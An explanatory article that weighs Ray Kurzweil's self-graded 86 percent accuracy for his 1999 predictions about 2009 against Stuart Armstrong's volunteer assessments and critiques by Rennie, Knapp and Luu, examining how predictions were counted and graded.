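# How accurate were Ray Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2009?

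## What did Kurzweil predict for 2009?

*The Age of Spiritual Machines* is a 1999 book about the future of computing by the American inventor Ray Kurzweil. One chapter describes life in 2009 and makes well over a hundred predictions. Kurzweil graded 86 percent of his predictions correct or essentially correct. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford University, recruited volunteers to grade them too, and reported in *Assessing Kurzweil: the results* (2013) that they had marked fewer than half true or weakly true.

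Kurzweil was already well known when the book came out. He had founded companies that made optical character recognition software (which turns images of print into text), music synthesizers, speech recognition and reading machines for blind people, and he received the 1999 National Medal of Technology, according to Edge's *The Singularity*. Much of his picture of 2009 concerns the kinds of product he was building. By his own account he wrote the book in 1996 and 1997, twelve or thirteen years before 2009. Viking's publication date was 1 January 1999, but Chet Raymo reviewed the book in the *Boston Globe* on 27 December 1998, according to a summary of the review in *Spiritual computers*, a message to an internet mailing list.

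### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil took up forecasting to time his own inventions, because he believed that most inventions fail by arriving too early or too late. He called the regularity he found in his data the law of accelerating returns. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) states that the capacity of information technologies and their price-performance (how much computing, say, a dollar buys) grow along predictable exponential curves, even through wars and recessions. Exponential growth means doubling at regular intervals. For example, he says the amount of information that a given slice of radio spectrum can carry doubles every 30 months, and so grows sixteenfold in a decade; something that doubles every year grows about a thousandfold. He attributes this growth to feedback, as engineers use the latest technology to build the next. Any single technique eventually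 runs out of room, but the slowdown pushes engineers to develop a successor, as when transistors replaced vacuum tubes and integrated circuits replaced transistors. Kurzweil counts Moore's law, the doubling of the number of components on a chip every two years, as only the fifth such technique in a series that began with the US census of 1890. He does not claim to know which company or technical standard will win, and he excludes products that are not information technologies, such as razors. He also had to rely on his own judgment about whether people would want to wear a computer or talk to one, because the law does not cover such preferences.

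### The chapter on 2009

The book has similar chapters for 2019, 2029 and 2099, and some themes recur across them. For example, Kurzweil predicted that matching the raw computing capacity of a human brain would take a supercomputer in 2009 but only a $4,000 machine in 2019, and that by 2029 $1,000 would buy the capacity of a thousand brains. He writes in the present tense, as if reporting from each year. For 2009 he covers computers, education, disability, communication, business, politics, the arts, warfare, medicine and philosophy. Computers and education account for 47 of the 147 predictions he later counted.

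Kurzweil attaches no probabilities to his predictions. When a forecaster gives a large number of events a 70 percent chance each, a checker can see whether about 70 percent of them happened. Kurzweil's chapter can't be tested this way, because it states the claims he thought nearly certain and those he thought merely likely in the same present tense. He does say how far some changes have gone by 2009. Dictation software produces the majority of text, "but keyboards are still used". Researchers have demonstrated autonomous machines built atom by atom, but nobody yet considers the technology practical. These qualifications are often safer predictions than the claims they accompany, and the checker has to decide how much weight to give each.

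A few of the predictions contain numbers that are easy to check. Kurzweil expected supercomputers to perform 20 million billion calculations per second (20 petaflops), his estimate of the hardware capacity of the brain. In late 2010 the world's fastest supercomputer, China's Tianhe-1A, reached about an eighth of that. He also expected a $1,000 personal computer to perform about a trillion calculations per second. This prediction is nearly as definite, but judging it requires deciding whether the peak speed of a graphics card counts.

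Far more often, the prediction depends on a word of degree. Kurzweil predicted that individuals would "primarily" use portable computers, that personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry", and that people would "typically" have at least a dozen computers on and around their bodies, joined in a small local network. He set no threshold for any of these words, so two people who agree on every fact about 2009 can still disagree about how to grade the predictions. Some of the nouns are ambiguous too. A music player contains a computer, but few readers in 1999 would have called it a personal computer.

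Some of Kurzweil's predictions continue trends that were already visible in the 1990s: portable computers become much lighter and thinner, China emerges as an economic power, and interest in neural networks increases. Someone who simply expected those trends to continue might have predicted the same. His prediction about intelligent roads is bold both about the technology and about how far it has spread. He has these roads in use by 2009, mainly for long-distance travel. The car's guidance system locks on to control sensors in the highway and the driver can sit back and relax, while local roads remain mostly conventional. Kurzweil also describes eyeglasses with a tiny laser that projects images onto the wearer's retina. This was a striking idea in 1999, but he says only that such displays "are also used", so a few hundred pairs might be enough to make the prediction true.

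### Four ways of counting

Kurzweil did not number his predictions in the book, so everyone who has graded them has had to decide where one ends and the next begins. In *Kurzweil's predictions* (2012), Armstrong counted 63 prediction paragraphs in the chapter and drew ten at random to grade. He did not trust one person's opinion of ten paragraphs, so later that year, in *Checking Kurzweil's track record* (2012), he asked for volunteers to each research a random selection. For this larger exercise he transcribed the predictions into 172 short statements. Kurzweil himself counted 108 predictions in January 2010, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*, and 147 in the same chapter in his longer report that October.

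The paragraph about students shows how much the score can depend on how predictions are divided. Kurzweil predicted that in 2009 students of all ages would typically have their own computer, a thin tablet weighing under a pound, and would use it mainly by voice and by pointing with a device that looks like a pencil. Keyboards would still exist, but most text would come from speaking, and learning materials would arrive over a wireless connection. In his first exercise, Armstrong counted all of this as one prediction and marked it weakly false. Kurzweil divided it into four predictions and gave each a different grade. He graded the tablet essentially correct, his label for something he expected to come true within a couple of years, voice and stylus partially correct, spoken text wrong, and wireless learning materials correct. Kurzweil therefore scored two successes out of four where Armstrong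 scored a single miss, although they differed little about the facts and both thought the claim about speech had failed.

Kurzweil did not always split a paragraph into separate predictions. In another paragraph, he described "language user interfaces", programs that understand spoken requests. In five sentences, he predicted that these programs would be ubiquitous, handle routine business precisely, keep to narrow tasks and frequently have animated personalities, and that dealing with one of these personalities would be like a video call with a person, except that the person is simulated. He counted the whole paragraph as one prediction and graded it partially correct, so it could count against him only once, however many of its sentences were false. In Armstrong's list of 172 statements, the sentence about animated personalities is a separate statement, number 20 (*Assessing Kurzweil: the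 gory details*, 2013).

Some claims are also counted twice. Kurzweil's October report has two entries for the claim that most users keep their digital possessions on a server, one for documents, music and films and one for virtual reality environments, and he marked both correct. The claim that most text comes from dictation appears twice in the chapter itself, once under computers and once under education. Kurzweil graded the first partially correct and the second wrong. None of the four totals is a better count of the chapter's predictions than the others, so a percentage correct means little unless the reader knows what the grader counted.

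### The first verdicts

Readers started checking the predictions before the decade was over. In May 2008 a member of the forum of the Immortality Institute (ImmInst), a group interested in extending human life, compiled a list of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and artificial intelligence, reprinted it that December in *Disappointment in the Future* (2008). The reprinted list has 31 items, most of them loose paraphrases, and is far from a fair sample of the chapter. It includes portable computers, reading machines, translating telephones and a growing neo-Luddite movement, but nothing on warfare or medicine and neither of the computing speeds Kurzweil predicted.

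With a year still to go, Yudkowsky thought the list was "not looking good". He was criticizing Kurzweil's method and did not want readers to conclude that technology moves slowly. He asked where Kurzweil was getting "all these burdensome details". The details are burdensome because a prediction with several parts comes true only if every part does, so each added detail can only lower its chances. If five independent details each have an 80 percent chance, all five will come true about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The prediction about the student's computer, for example, specified its weight, voice control and a pencil-like pointer. Yudkowsky thought that readers who laughed at the list and then offered an amazing future of their own had missed the point.

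Several commenters scored the list. One found 9 of the 31 items right on a generous reading and 2 on a strict one. Another thought that about one in six had come true and that another sixth would follow within five to eight years. A third commenter gave Kurzweil 6 out of 7 on the purely technical predictions and 5 out of 24 on those that depended on how society would take up the technology. These were quick impressions, formed without common rules and a year before the predictions were due. One commenter objected that, under Kurzweil's theory of exponential growth, quite a few of the predictions should come true only in the last year of the decade.

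Another reader noticed that many of the failures had a single cause. Dictation, spoken commands and live captions for deaf people all depend on speech recognition, and translating telephones need both speech recognition and machine translation. Because Kurzweil's optimism about speech recognition affected several parts of the chapter, the misses in any count are not independent of one another. Another commenter pointed out that speech recognition was the one field on the list in which he was an acknowledged expert.

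Michael Anissimov, who wrote the futurist blog *Accelerating Future*, published his verdict after the deadline. In a post of January 2010 he named seven of the predictions as failures, and Kurzweil replied with his tally of 108. By October Kurzweil was answering a number of critics, whom his report leaves unnamed. The predictions that he defends against them in its opening pages are these:

- personal computers embedded in clothing and jewelry
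- portable computers without keyboards
- displays that project images directly onto the eyes
- three-dimensional chips in common use
- telephones that translate speech
- warfare dominated by unmanned aircraft
- a supercomputer that runs at 20 petaflops

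## How did Kurzweil arrive at 86 percent?

Kurzweil gave two tallies in 2010, and the 86 percent comes from the later one. In January he wrote to Michael Anissimov, who had listed seven failed predictions on his blog, and objected that Anissimov had picked them from a total of 108. IEEE Spectrum quoted the letter. By Kurzweil's count, 89 of the 108 were entirely correct by the end of 2009, and another 13 were "essentially correct". Three were partially correct, two looked about ten years off, and one, which he had meant as a joke, was wrong. He promised an analysis of every prediction.

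That analysis is the long report dated October 2010, in which Kurzweil divided the same chapter into 147 predictions.

| Kurzweil's grade | Letter, January 2010 | Report, October 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Entirely correct | 89 (82%) | 115 (78%) |
| Essentially correct | 13 (12%) | 12 (8%) |
| Partially correct | 3 (3%) | 17 (12%) |
| Wrong, or about ten years off | 3 (3%) | 3 (2%) |
| Total | 108 | 147 |
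| Top two grades together | 102 (94%) | 127 (86%) |

The score fell by eight points as the list grew by 39 predictions. The share given the top grade fell from 82 to 78 percent. Most of the drop came from partially correct predictions, which rose from 3 to 17. The number of failures stayed at three, and they are probably the same three, since Kurzweil's comments on them in October match his descriptions in the letter. He did not list the other 105 in January, so nobody can tell whether he graded more strictly in October or added weaker predictions.

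### Kurzweil's rules

Kurzweil argues that he made his predictions by decade, not by year, so he counts those that came true a year or two late as essentially correct. There are 12 of these. Without them he would still have 78 percent, so most of his score depends on how he interpreted the predictions he graded correct outright.

He defends the grace period by citing a bet. In 2002 he and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor put up $20,000 on whether a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. A computer passes by convincing human judges in conversation that it is a person. In a film Kurzweil made about his ideas, an artificial intelligence called Ramona fails the test in 2029 and passes it in 2033. Kurzweil accepts that Kapor would then have won the money. But he says Kapor thinks computers are centuries away from passing, if they ever will. Kurzweil therefore argues that a pass in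 2033 would still show he had been essentially right about the future.

This is a reasonable answer to someone who thinks a technology is centuries away. It is less convincing for grading the 2009 chapter, because a critic can believe that translating telephones are coming and still point out that they were late. Dates also matter a great deal to Kurzweil, who took up forecasting to time his inventions. John Rennie, a former editor in chief of *Scientific American*, wrote in IEEE Spectrum that a company that had relied on Kurzweil's dates for automated driving or speech translation could have been in trouble.

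One critic called Kurzweil's prediction of a 20-petaflop supercomputer "wildly, laughably wrong", and the fastest machine of late 2010 was nearly eight times too slow. Kurzweil measures such a miss by how late the prediction comes true. If speed doubles every year, an eightfold shortfall is a delay of three years. He graded the prediction essentially correct because IBM was already building Sequoia, a 20-petaflop machine due for delivery in 2011 and operation in 2012. He later defined that grade as covering predictions that came true in 2010 or 2011, so Sequoia qualifies only if delivery, rather than operation, counts as coming true.

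His other rules concern the meaning of words. He doesn't take "common" to mean universal, or even a majority. He counts any device that contains a processor and serves an individual as a "personal computer", because he thinks it unfair to apply today's marketing categories to a text from the 1990s. He also accuses his critics of selection bias, saying that one of them listed three accurate predictions and five false ones but left out almost all of the 127 he counts as successes. He is right that a list of failures can't establish the overall percentage, but the predictions on it may still be wrong.

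### How he graded individual predictions

Kurzweil had predicted that personal computers would be commonly embedded in clothing and in jewelry such as rings, earrings and wristwatches, and he graded this correct. His evidence includes phones carried in shirt pockets, iPods clipped to sleeves, and jackets with as many as 24 hidden pockets for gadgets. Phones were common, but a phone in a pocket is not embedded in the shirt. His better examples include a running shoe with a microprocessor in its sole that adjusts the firmness, and health monitors woven into underwear, but these were hardly common.

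Kurzweil predicted that people would typically have at least a dozen networked computers on and around their bodies. To grade this, he imagines someone at a desk who might have a phone, a camera, an iPod or a wireless headset in their pockets, and a notebook computer and a printer in front of them. Some of these devices contain more than one processor, and he counts each core of the new two-, four- and eight-core chips as a computer. He concludes that the total is close to a dozen and grades the prediction essentially correct, though a printer on a desk is an odd thing to count as part of a network around the body.

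He uses similar arithmetic for the prediction that the average household would have more than a hundred computers. The research firm VDC put the average at about 30 per home, not including cars. Kurzweil adds about three dozen for a car and says the total for many homes is approximately 100. Those figures add up to about 66, but he also graded this prediction essentially correct.

Kurzweil also uses "portable computers" to mean different things in different entries. To show that people primarily use portable computers, he cites sales figures for laptops, which overtook desktops worldwide in the third quarter of 2008 by 38.6 million to 38.5 million. He also measures how much lighter portable computers have become by comparing two laptops. But for the prediction that most portable computers have no keyboards, he expands the category to include music players, cameras and game consoles, and grades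 that prediction correct as well. It would be false if he counted only laptops. He justifies the wider category by quoting the rest of the original passage, which is about devices that make phone calls, access the Web, monitor the body and give directions. Few cameras or music players did any of this in 2009.

Kurzweil predicted that translating telephones would be commonly used for many language pairs. His main example is Jibbigo, an iPhone app that translated between spoken Spanish and English when it went on sale in October 2009. Versions for Japanese, Chinese and Iraqi Arabic followed in 2010. He concedes that how common such translation was is debatable, and grades the prediction essentially correct. In the same chapter, he also predicted that machines made for deaf people would translate speech, and that hearing people would commonly use them for this. He graded that prediction correct,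 based on the same app.

His claim about three-dimensional chips, which stack circuits in layers, changed during the year. In the January letter he wrote that "many if not most" semiconductors were already of this kind. Rennie disputed this in IEEE Spectrum, calling the chips a niche product. He cited a 2008 forecast by the market research firm Yole Développement that they would reach about 25 percent of the memory market by 2015, and only about 6 percent of the rest of the semiconductor market. In the longer report, Kurzweil said they were the majority only among camera sensors and MEMS (microscopic mechanical devices, such as motion sensors). He also argued that any stacked chip should count, because he had contrasted these chips with "older single-layer chips". This is a fair reading of "three-dimensional", but it does not make the chips common, and he still graded the prediction correct.

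Kurzweil graded some predictions correct by defining their terms more broadly than most readers would have. For example, he predicted that at least half of all transactions would take place online. A reader might think of shopping, but Kurzweil graded the prediction correct by pointing to banks and financial markets, where computers trade trillions of dollars of currency every day.

Some of his predictions were correct even without generous grading. He predicted palm-sized machines that would read books, signs and displays aloud to blind people, and in 2008 his own company began selling one that ran on a mobile phone and did what he had described. He graded nine of the ten predictions about disability correct, and for six of the ten he cites products from companies he founded, which gives him a reason to be generous.

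### The predictions he marked down

Only three predictions received the grade "wrong":

- Most text is created by speaking. Kurzweil thought this might plausibly come true within ten years.
- Intelligent roads are in use for long-distance travel. He put this about ten years off.
- A company west of the Mississippi and north of the Mason-Dixon line is worth more than a trillion dollars. He meant Microsoft, which was worth about a quarter of that in 2010.

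Kurzweil jokes that PetroChina briefly passed a trillion dollars in market value in 2007, and that Beijing is west of the Mississippi. He still marked the prediction wrong because he had not been thinking of foreign companies.

A stricter grader might have put several of the 17 partially correct predictions on the same list. For example, Kurzweil predicted that deaf people would commonly carry machines that display what others are saying, and that these would have eliminated the main communication handicap of deafness. He says in his report that the speech recognition exists but that its maker has not yet aimed a product at deaf users. He also expected loudspeakers to be giving way to tiny chips that use ultrasound to place sound anywhere in a room. The principle worked, but he acknowledges that no consumer product used it. He also predicted that workers would have won continuing education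 as a primary right of employment. As evidence he cites a survey in which 63 percent of personnel managers said their companies helped pay for undergraduate study, but this is a benefit rather than a right.

These grades don't raise the 86 percent, because partially correct predictions count as misses in that figure. But they do keep the share he calls wrong down to 2 percent.

### Evidence from after 2009

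Kurzweil says he graded the predictions as of the end of 2009, but some of his evidence is from later. He had predicted that telephone calls would routinely include high-resolution moving images. In his report he admits that most American wireless carriers do not yet offer video calling, then cites Apple's FaceTime, introduced in June 2010, along with older services such as Skype. He graded this prediction correct, though by his own rules it should be essentially correct at best. He was stricter about the prediction that most purchases of books, music, videos and games would involve no physical object. He writes that this was "not quite realized in 2009" but was largely true in 2010, and he graded it essentially correct.

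Another late example is eLEGS, a powered exoskeleton that Berkeley Bionics unveiled in October 2010. Kurzweil cites it to support his prediction that "walking machines" would enable paraplegic people to walk and climb stairs. His main example for that prediction is the iBot, a wheelchair that climbs stairs but doesn't enable its user to walk.

The report was also revised after October 2010, the date on its cover. In it, Kurzweil mentions a Samsung announcement from December and gives the level of the Dow Jones index on 16 December. He also writes that Facebook has over 800 million active users, a figure it did not reach until 2011. He quoted the same totals in March 2012, so the revisions did not change them. But the text can't be read as a record of what he knew in October 2010, let alone at the end of 2009.

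### Rennie and Knapp

Rennie wrote his article in late 2010 without having seen the long report. He was answering the January letter, and he mainly argued that most of Kurzweil's predictions have so many loopholes that they "border on the unfalsifiable". For example, Kurzweil said in a 2005 talk that computers would disappear by 2010. Rennie argued in IEEE Spectrum that if this only meant that phones and other small devices would take over some of the work of computers, it had already happened by the time of the talk, and that if it meant more, it was false.

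Rennie also thought Kurzweil was having it both ways by making a cautious claim and a bold one about the same cancer treatments. In the main text of the 1999 book, Kurzweil suggests that drugs that block the growth of blood vessels will help to reduce cancer. The book also contains a conversation in which a fictional woman from the future tells him that this was an understatement and that such treatments have eliminated most forms of cancer as a major killer. Kurzweil answers that he had not been willing to predict that.

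Kurzweil had told Anissimov that he welcomed accountability for futurists, provided that reviewers avoided selection bias and "myopic interpretations" of his words. Rennie replied that Kurzweil's own defenses rely on precise wording whenever that helps him. The long report supports Rennie's point. When Kurzweil grades his prediction that cables are disappearing, he notes that he never said they would have fully disappeared, but he counts a computer carried in a pocket as embedded in clothing. Still, calling the whole chapter "unfalsifiable" goes too far, since Kurzweil himself found 20 predictions that had not come true or had only partly come true. He also objected to Rennie's article, especially to the word "foolproof". According to an editor's note of 30 December 2010, Rennie never used that word, and an editing error had put it into his text.

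Alex Knapp, a writer at *Forbes*, graded twelve of the predictions in March 2012 and concluded that they were mostly inaccurate. According to The New Atlantis, he called the claim of continued economic expansion "wrong in every way" because the technology bubble had burst and a decade of stagnation had followed. Kurzweil had graded a very similar claim correct in his report. Kurzweil's figures show that American output, adjusted for inflation, grew in every year of the decade except 2009 and ended it about a fifth higher. But he had predicted "continuous economic expansion and prosperity" with "occasional corrections", and it is a matter of opinion whether the financial crisis was an occasional correction.

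*Forbes* published Kurzweil's reply in full the next day, and 33rd Square's *Ray Kurzweil Defends His Predictions* (2012) includes a long extract. Kurzweil objected that Knapp had assessed only twelve of his 147 predictions, and called the analysis of those twelve "idiosyncratic and biased". Kurzweil had predicted that most text would be dictated, which Knapp called "not even close". Kurzweil answered that people often dictated messages to their phones, and that speaking to Apple's assistant Siri also creates text. This shows that dictation had become popular, but not that it produced most text. His case on medicine was stronger. By his account, Knapp had taken bioengineering to mean gene therapy and so rejected a prediction about bioengineered treatments, though that definition would exclude stem cell treatments for damaged hearts.

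Kurzweil also cited self-driving cars as evidence that he graded strictly. He wrote that he had marked that prediction wrong because the technology was still experimental, even though Google's cars had already driven more than 200,000 miles in traffic, Nevada had issued rules for driverless vehicles, and people had praised his foresight. The grade was right, but a stronger reason for it is that he had predicted highways with built-in sensors to guide the cars, whereas Google's cars carried their own sensors and drove on ordinary roads.

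The New Atlantis was not quite fair when it complained that Kurzweil had cited a detailed report in his favor without mentioning that he wrote it, since he calls it "my report" in the extract. But he also calls it "detailed and carefully researched", and readers who saw the percentage elsewhere were not always told that he had graded his own predictions.

### What became of the figure

Peter Diamandis, who founded Singularity University with Kurzweil, has done much to spread the number. In *futurist predictions*, the programmer Dan Luu quotes an article by Diamandis that refers to "the 147 predictions that Kurzweil has made since the 1990's" and calls the 86 percent accuracy stunning. Those 147 predictions come from one chapter, and they exclude his predictions for 2019 and later and everything in his other books. Diamandis's wording makes the grade sound as if it covered everything Kurzweil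 had predicted in two decades.

Diamandis was still using the figure in early 2026, in Metatrends' *Ray Kurzweil, The Man Who Predicted the Future (with 86% Accuracy)*. This time he said that the assessment was Kurzweil's own. But his examples were the collapse of the Soviet Union, the defeat of the world chess champion and the growth of the internet, which all come from Kurzweil's 1990 book and are not among the 147 predictions. He then used the record to support Kurzweil's prediction of human-level artificial intelligence by 2029. The same newsletter offered readers a ticket to an event with Kurzweil if they bought 100 copies of Diamandis's new book.

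Other writers repeat the number with varying care. Digital Watch's *Most transformative decade begins as Kurzweil’s AI vision unfolds* mentions a "claimed accuracy rate of over 85 percent" but describes the 147 predictions as quantifiable, though only a few contain a number. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) is more careful, attributing the 86 percent to Kurzweil and adding that some independent estimates have been much lower. It also credits him with foreseeing that drones would be commonplace in military conflicts by 2009, but he had actually predicted that unmanned aircraft would dominate warfare.

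## What did the volunteer graders find?

Armstrong did his first test alone in 2012, grading ten random paragraphs. He gave no credit for near misses and ignored how easy or hard a prediction had been. But he accepted anything that had come true by the end of 2011, because he suspected that Kurzweil had forced many of his ideas into a ten-year format. He read Kurzweil's own grades only after he had finished.

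Armstrong marked five of the ten paragraphs true or weakly true. They covered disappearing cables, programs that understand speech, computers in schools, reading machines for blind people and powered walking aids for paraplegic people. The four he marked false or weakly false were about dictation, the student's tablet, intelligent roads and virtual reality entertainment. He could not decide about the tenth, in which Kurzweil predicted continuing concern about an underclass of stable size. Income inequality had risen, which suggested a growing underclass, but graduation rates had risen too, which suggested a shrinking one, and Armstrong refused to average the two into "stable". He could also be more lenient than Kurzweil. He marked the paragraph on speech-driven programs weakly true, largely because of Apple's Siri, while Kurzweil gave himself only "partially correct".

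Armstrong had graded only ten paragraphs, so he calculated which success rates were plausible for the whole chapter. He started by treating every rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely, then weighted each rate by how likely it made his grades. If a share p of all the paragraphs is true, the chance of drawing five true and four false ones is proportional to p⁵(1 − p)⁴. The undecided paragraph, which he treated as equally likely to be true or false, drops out of the formula. Five successes are very unlikely at a rate of 10 percent, as are four failures at 90 percent, so most of the probability is near the middle. The result is a Beta(6, 5) distribution with a mean of 6/11, or about 54.5 percent.

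On this curve, the true rate has only about a 0.7 percent chance of being 86 percent or higher. Armstrong then changed some of his grades in Kurzweil's favor. When he counted the paragraphs on the underclass and virtual reality as true, the chance rose to about 6 percent. When he also changed another failure to a success, it rose to 19 percent.

The calculation accounts for the chance of an unlucky sample but not for grading mistakes, and readers who graded the same ten paragraphs themselves gave lower scores. It also compares Armstrong's long paragraphs with Kurzweil's 147 shorter predictions, which may not have the same success rate. Still, it cast doubt on the 86 percent figure.

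### How the volunteers worked

For the larger exercise, Armstrong asked for volunteers on LessWrong and on Reddit's futurology forum. Eighteen people offered to help, and nine of them submitted grades. Each worked through Armstrong's 172 short statements in a different random order, which kept them from picking the ones they found easiest or already had opinions about. According to *Assessing Kurzweil*, they departed from the order only three times, apparently by accident. One volunteer graded ten statements, and Olivia Schaefer graded all 172. The nine produced 531 grades, an average of 59 per person and about three per statement.

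Armstrong gave the predictions until the end of 2011 to come true, and they had to come true in the United States unless Kurzweil had specified another place. The volunteers had to decide for themselves what words such as "many" and "routinely" meant, by imagining how they would have understood them in 1999. Armstrong told them not to give Kurzweil the benefit of the doubt when a statement was ambiguous.

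Armstrong warned the volunteers about hindsight with a made-up prediction, "Two mighty towers will fall". After 2001 it seems to describe the attacks on the World Trade Center, but before then a reader might have expected the decline of two institutions, or a film of Tolkien's *The Two Towers*. He also suggested that the volunteers ask whether someone who believed a prediction in 1999 could have made their life better than someone who did not.

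Two more rules affected the score. Volunteers had to grade each statement separately from its neighbors, and they could not mark it down for being obvious. For example, they would have to grade "Computers will get faster" as true. In a comment on *Assessing Kurzweil*, one volunteer wrote that the prediction of intelligent roads had failed, but the next statement, that local roads were still mostly conventional, had to count as true. The volunteer thought the final percentage was useful for comparison with Kurzweil's own score, but not for deciding how far to trust him.

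### The grades

| Grade | Number of grades | Share |
|---|---|---|
| True | 146 | 27% |
| Weakly true | 82 | 15% |
| Cannot decide | 58 | 11% |
| Weakly false | 73 | 14% |
| False | 172 | 32% |
| Total | 531 | |

The top two grades make up 43 percent of the total and the bottom two 46 percent. Leaving out the undecided grades raises the share of the top two only to 48 percent. Armstrong gives 42 percent for the top two, which is the sum of their rounded shares. The number of "false" grades equals the number of statements by coincidence. The gap between Kurzweil's grades and the volunteers' is widest for the top grade, which he gave to 78 percent of his predictions and which made up 27 percent of the volunteers' grades.

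Schaefer gave almost a third of the grades, so unusually harsh or generous grading by her could have distorted the total. Armstrong also calculated the shares for each volunteer separately and averaged them, which gave the person who graded ten statements as much influence as Schaefer. The results changed by only about one percentage point.

Malo Bourgon organized a second grading of the same statements on Youtopia, a website where volunteers earned points for their work. About five people gave 204 grades. Their grades were much harsher than those in the first grading, with 30 percent true or weakly true and 57 percent false or weakly false.

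The Youtopia result is weaker evidence, because the volunteers chose which statements to grade. Together they graded 171 of the 172 statements, but only 33 got a second grade. A volunteer with a low view of speech recognition could have graded all the statements about it. The volunteers also worked without the rule about ignoring neighboring statements. Still, the result suggests that the first nine volunteers were not unusually hostile to Kurzweil.

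### What Armstrong concluded

Armstrong wrote that Kurzweil "certainly can't claim an accuracy above 50%", far below Kurzweil's own figure, but still called him "an acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment". He repeated this view in 2014 in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, a paper he wrote with Kaj Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh. They found the score the volunteers gave Kurzweil impressive, because many of his predictions were quite specific and some had failed for that reason. For example, he had predicted that people would harvest unused computing power on the internet to create virtual supercomputers with the hardware capacity of a human brain.

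The three authors advised readers to pay more attention to Kurzweil's model of continuing exponential growth in computing than to his personal judgment. They rejected the broader version of his law of accelerating returns, which also covers the evolution of life, as "almost certainly in error". They distrusted his judgment because his high opinion of his own record suggested that he made poor use of feedback.

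The criticism of Kurzweil's self-assessment has better support than the praise for his model. He scored himself far higher than the volunteers did, however their grades are added up. But the volunteers did not separate the predictions that depended on faster computers from those that depended on his sense of what people would want, so their total doesn't show which kind was more accurate. Armstrong also said that even a true rate of 30 percent was much higher than chance. When a reader asked how he had calculated the chance rate, he replied that it was a subjective impression, because the predictions were too varied and ambiguous to establish a rate.

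### Weaknesses in the grading

The volunteers knew whose predictions they were grading. Armstrong thought hiding this would be impractical, because Kurzweil was well known among people who followed technology and anyone researching a statement online would probably come across his name. Several readers disagreed. One suggested hiring graders on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and discarding those who knew a lot about Kurzweil. The concern about bias was reasonable. One man who offered to help said beforehand that he thought Kurzweil's later book *The Singularity Is Near* was utterly wrongheaded and that he expected relatively few of the predictions to come true. Another reader stayed out partly because he already had a mildly negative view of Kurzweil's forecasting.

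A commenter on Armstrong's first test had proposed a further control, in which some graders would see a prediction as Kurzweil wrote it and others would see its opposite, such as "Technology X will not be ubiquitous". If people judged only the facts, the shares agreeing with the two versions should add up to no more than 100 percent. The commenter expected a higher total, as in experiments with horoscopes, because people tend to find some way to make a vague statement fit. The volunteer assessment did not include this control, so if the commenter was right, the volunteers' score may be too high, despite Armstrong's warning about ambiguity.

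Individual grades are also hard to check. Armstrong estimated that only about a quarter had a written comment, and he did not publish the comments because he thought publishing them would make the volunteers uncomfortable. A grade of "false" might mean that the volunteer had read "common" strictly, or had never heard of a product already on sale. One reader thought the second possibility was the strongest objection Kurzweil could raise. Kurzweil at least gives his evidence, so readers can dispute it.

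### Can the grades be added up?

In 2022 Luu, who had scored a different list of Kurzweil's predictions at 7 percent, argued that adding up all the volunteers' grades produced a "nonsensical number" because different people had graded different statements. He was mainly discussing Armstrong's later exercise on the predictions for 2019, but he thought the 2009 data were worse.

Luu is right that the 43 percent is a share of grades, not of predictions, so it does not mean that 74 of the 172 statements came true. The figure would be the same if all the volunteers had agreed on which 43 percent of the statements were true, or if 43 percent of the volunteers had accepted every statement and the rest had accepted none. Each statement also received only about three grades, too few for a reliable verdict on most of them individually.

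His other complaint is that graders skipped statements arbitrarily. This hardly applies to the 2009 predictions, because the volunteers almost always followed the order of their shuffled lists. Someone who grades the first 30 statements on a shuffled list has graded a random sample, so the share they mark true is a fair estimate of the share they would have marked true in the whole chapter. The total is therefore an average of nine people's opinions of the chapter, weighted by how many statements each graded. It would be misleading if the volunteers who graded the most were much harsher or more generous than the others, but then Armstrong's average by person would have differed from the total.

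Luu also describes the 2009 data differently from Armstrong. He counts 8 raters and 506 ratings, and says Armstrong rated every prediction himself. Armstrong reports 9 volunteers and 531 grades, and thanks Schaefer by name for grading everything. Armstrong's version is more likely to be correct, because he ran the exercise and a reader who looked at the raw data in January 2013 also counted nine raters. Luu may have overlooked one volunteer who gave 25 grades, which would account for the difference. Because the published data are anonymous, Luu may also have assumed the one complete set of grades was Armstrong's.

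The mistake matters because Luu recommends using Armstrong's ratings and discarding the rest. For the 2009 predictions, this would mean relying entirely on Schaefer. Grades from one careful grader are easier to interpret than a mixture from nine, but hers alone would not show how much the measured accuracy depends on who is grading.

Luu also distrusts graders from LessWrong because he has seen readers there upvote comments he considers obviously wrong. *Dan Luu on futurist predictions*, a reply on LessWrong in September 2022, points out that the graders were not a random sample of popular commenters, and that many had published enough for others to judge how well they reason. Luu preferred the approach of Arb Research, which graded three science fiction writers' predictions. Arb reviewed the answers itself and offered a bounty for errors, while Armstrong's exercise had no comparable check.

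### The predictions for 2019

Armstrong repeated the exercise in 2020 with the same book's predictions for 2019. He divided them into 105 statements and received 3,078 grades from 34 of the 46 volunteers who signed up. Twenty-four volunteers graded every statement.

He changed some of the rules for *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*. He told volunteers to count a statement as true only if it was true in 2019, and to ignore the effects of COVID-19, which had suddenly made Kurzweil's predictions about remote learning look better. But he left out the warning about the benefit of the doubt, and told them to use their intuition when Kurzweil's words were ambiguous. The second exercise was therefore stricter about dates and probably more lenient about wording.

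Kurzweil did much worse this time. Of the volunteers' grades, 52 percent were "false," and "false" or "weakly false" grades outnumbered "true" or "weakly true" ones by almost three to one. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, reported these figures in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022), but he called them percentages of predictions rather than grades. Luu had complained about this confusion.

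*Dan Luu on futurist predictions* recalculates the results without nine graders who had left substantial gaps, and removing them made no difference. The share of statements rated "true" depends on how the grades are combined. Of the 105 statements, 14 were true by their most common grade and six by their median grade. Only three had an average grade that rounded to "true", which is the figure Luu had used. The share therefore ranges from 3 to 13 percent, compared with 12 percent when all the grades are pooled.

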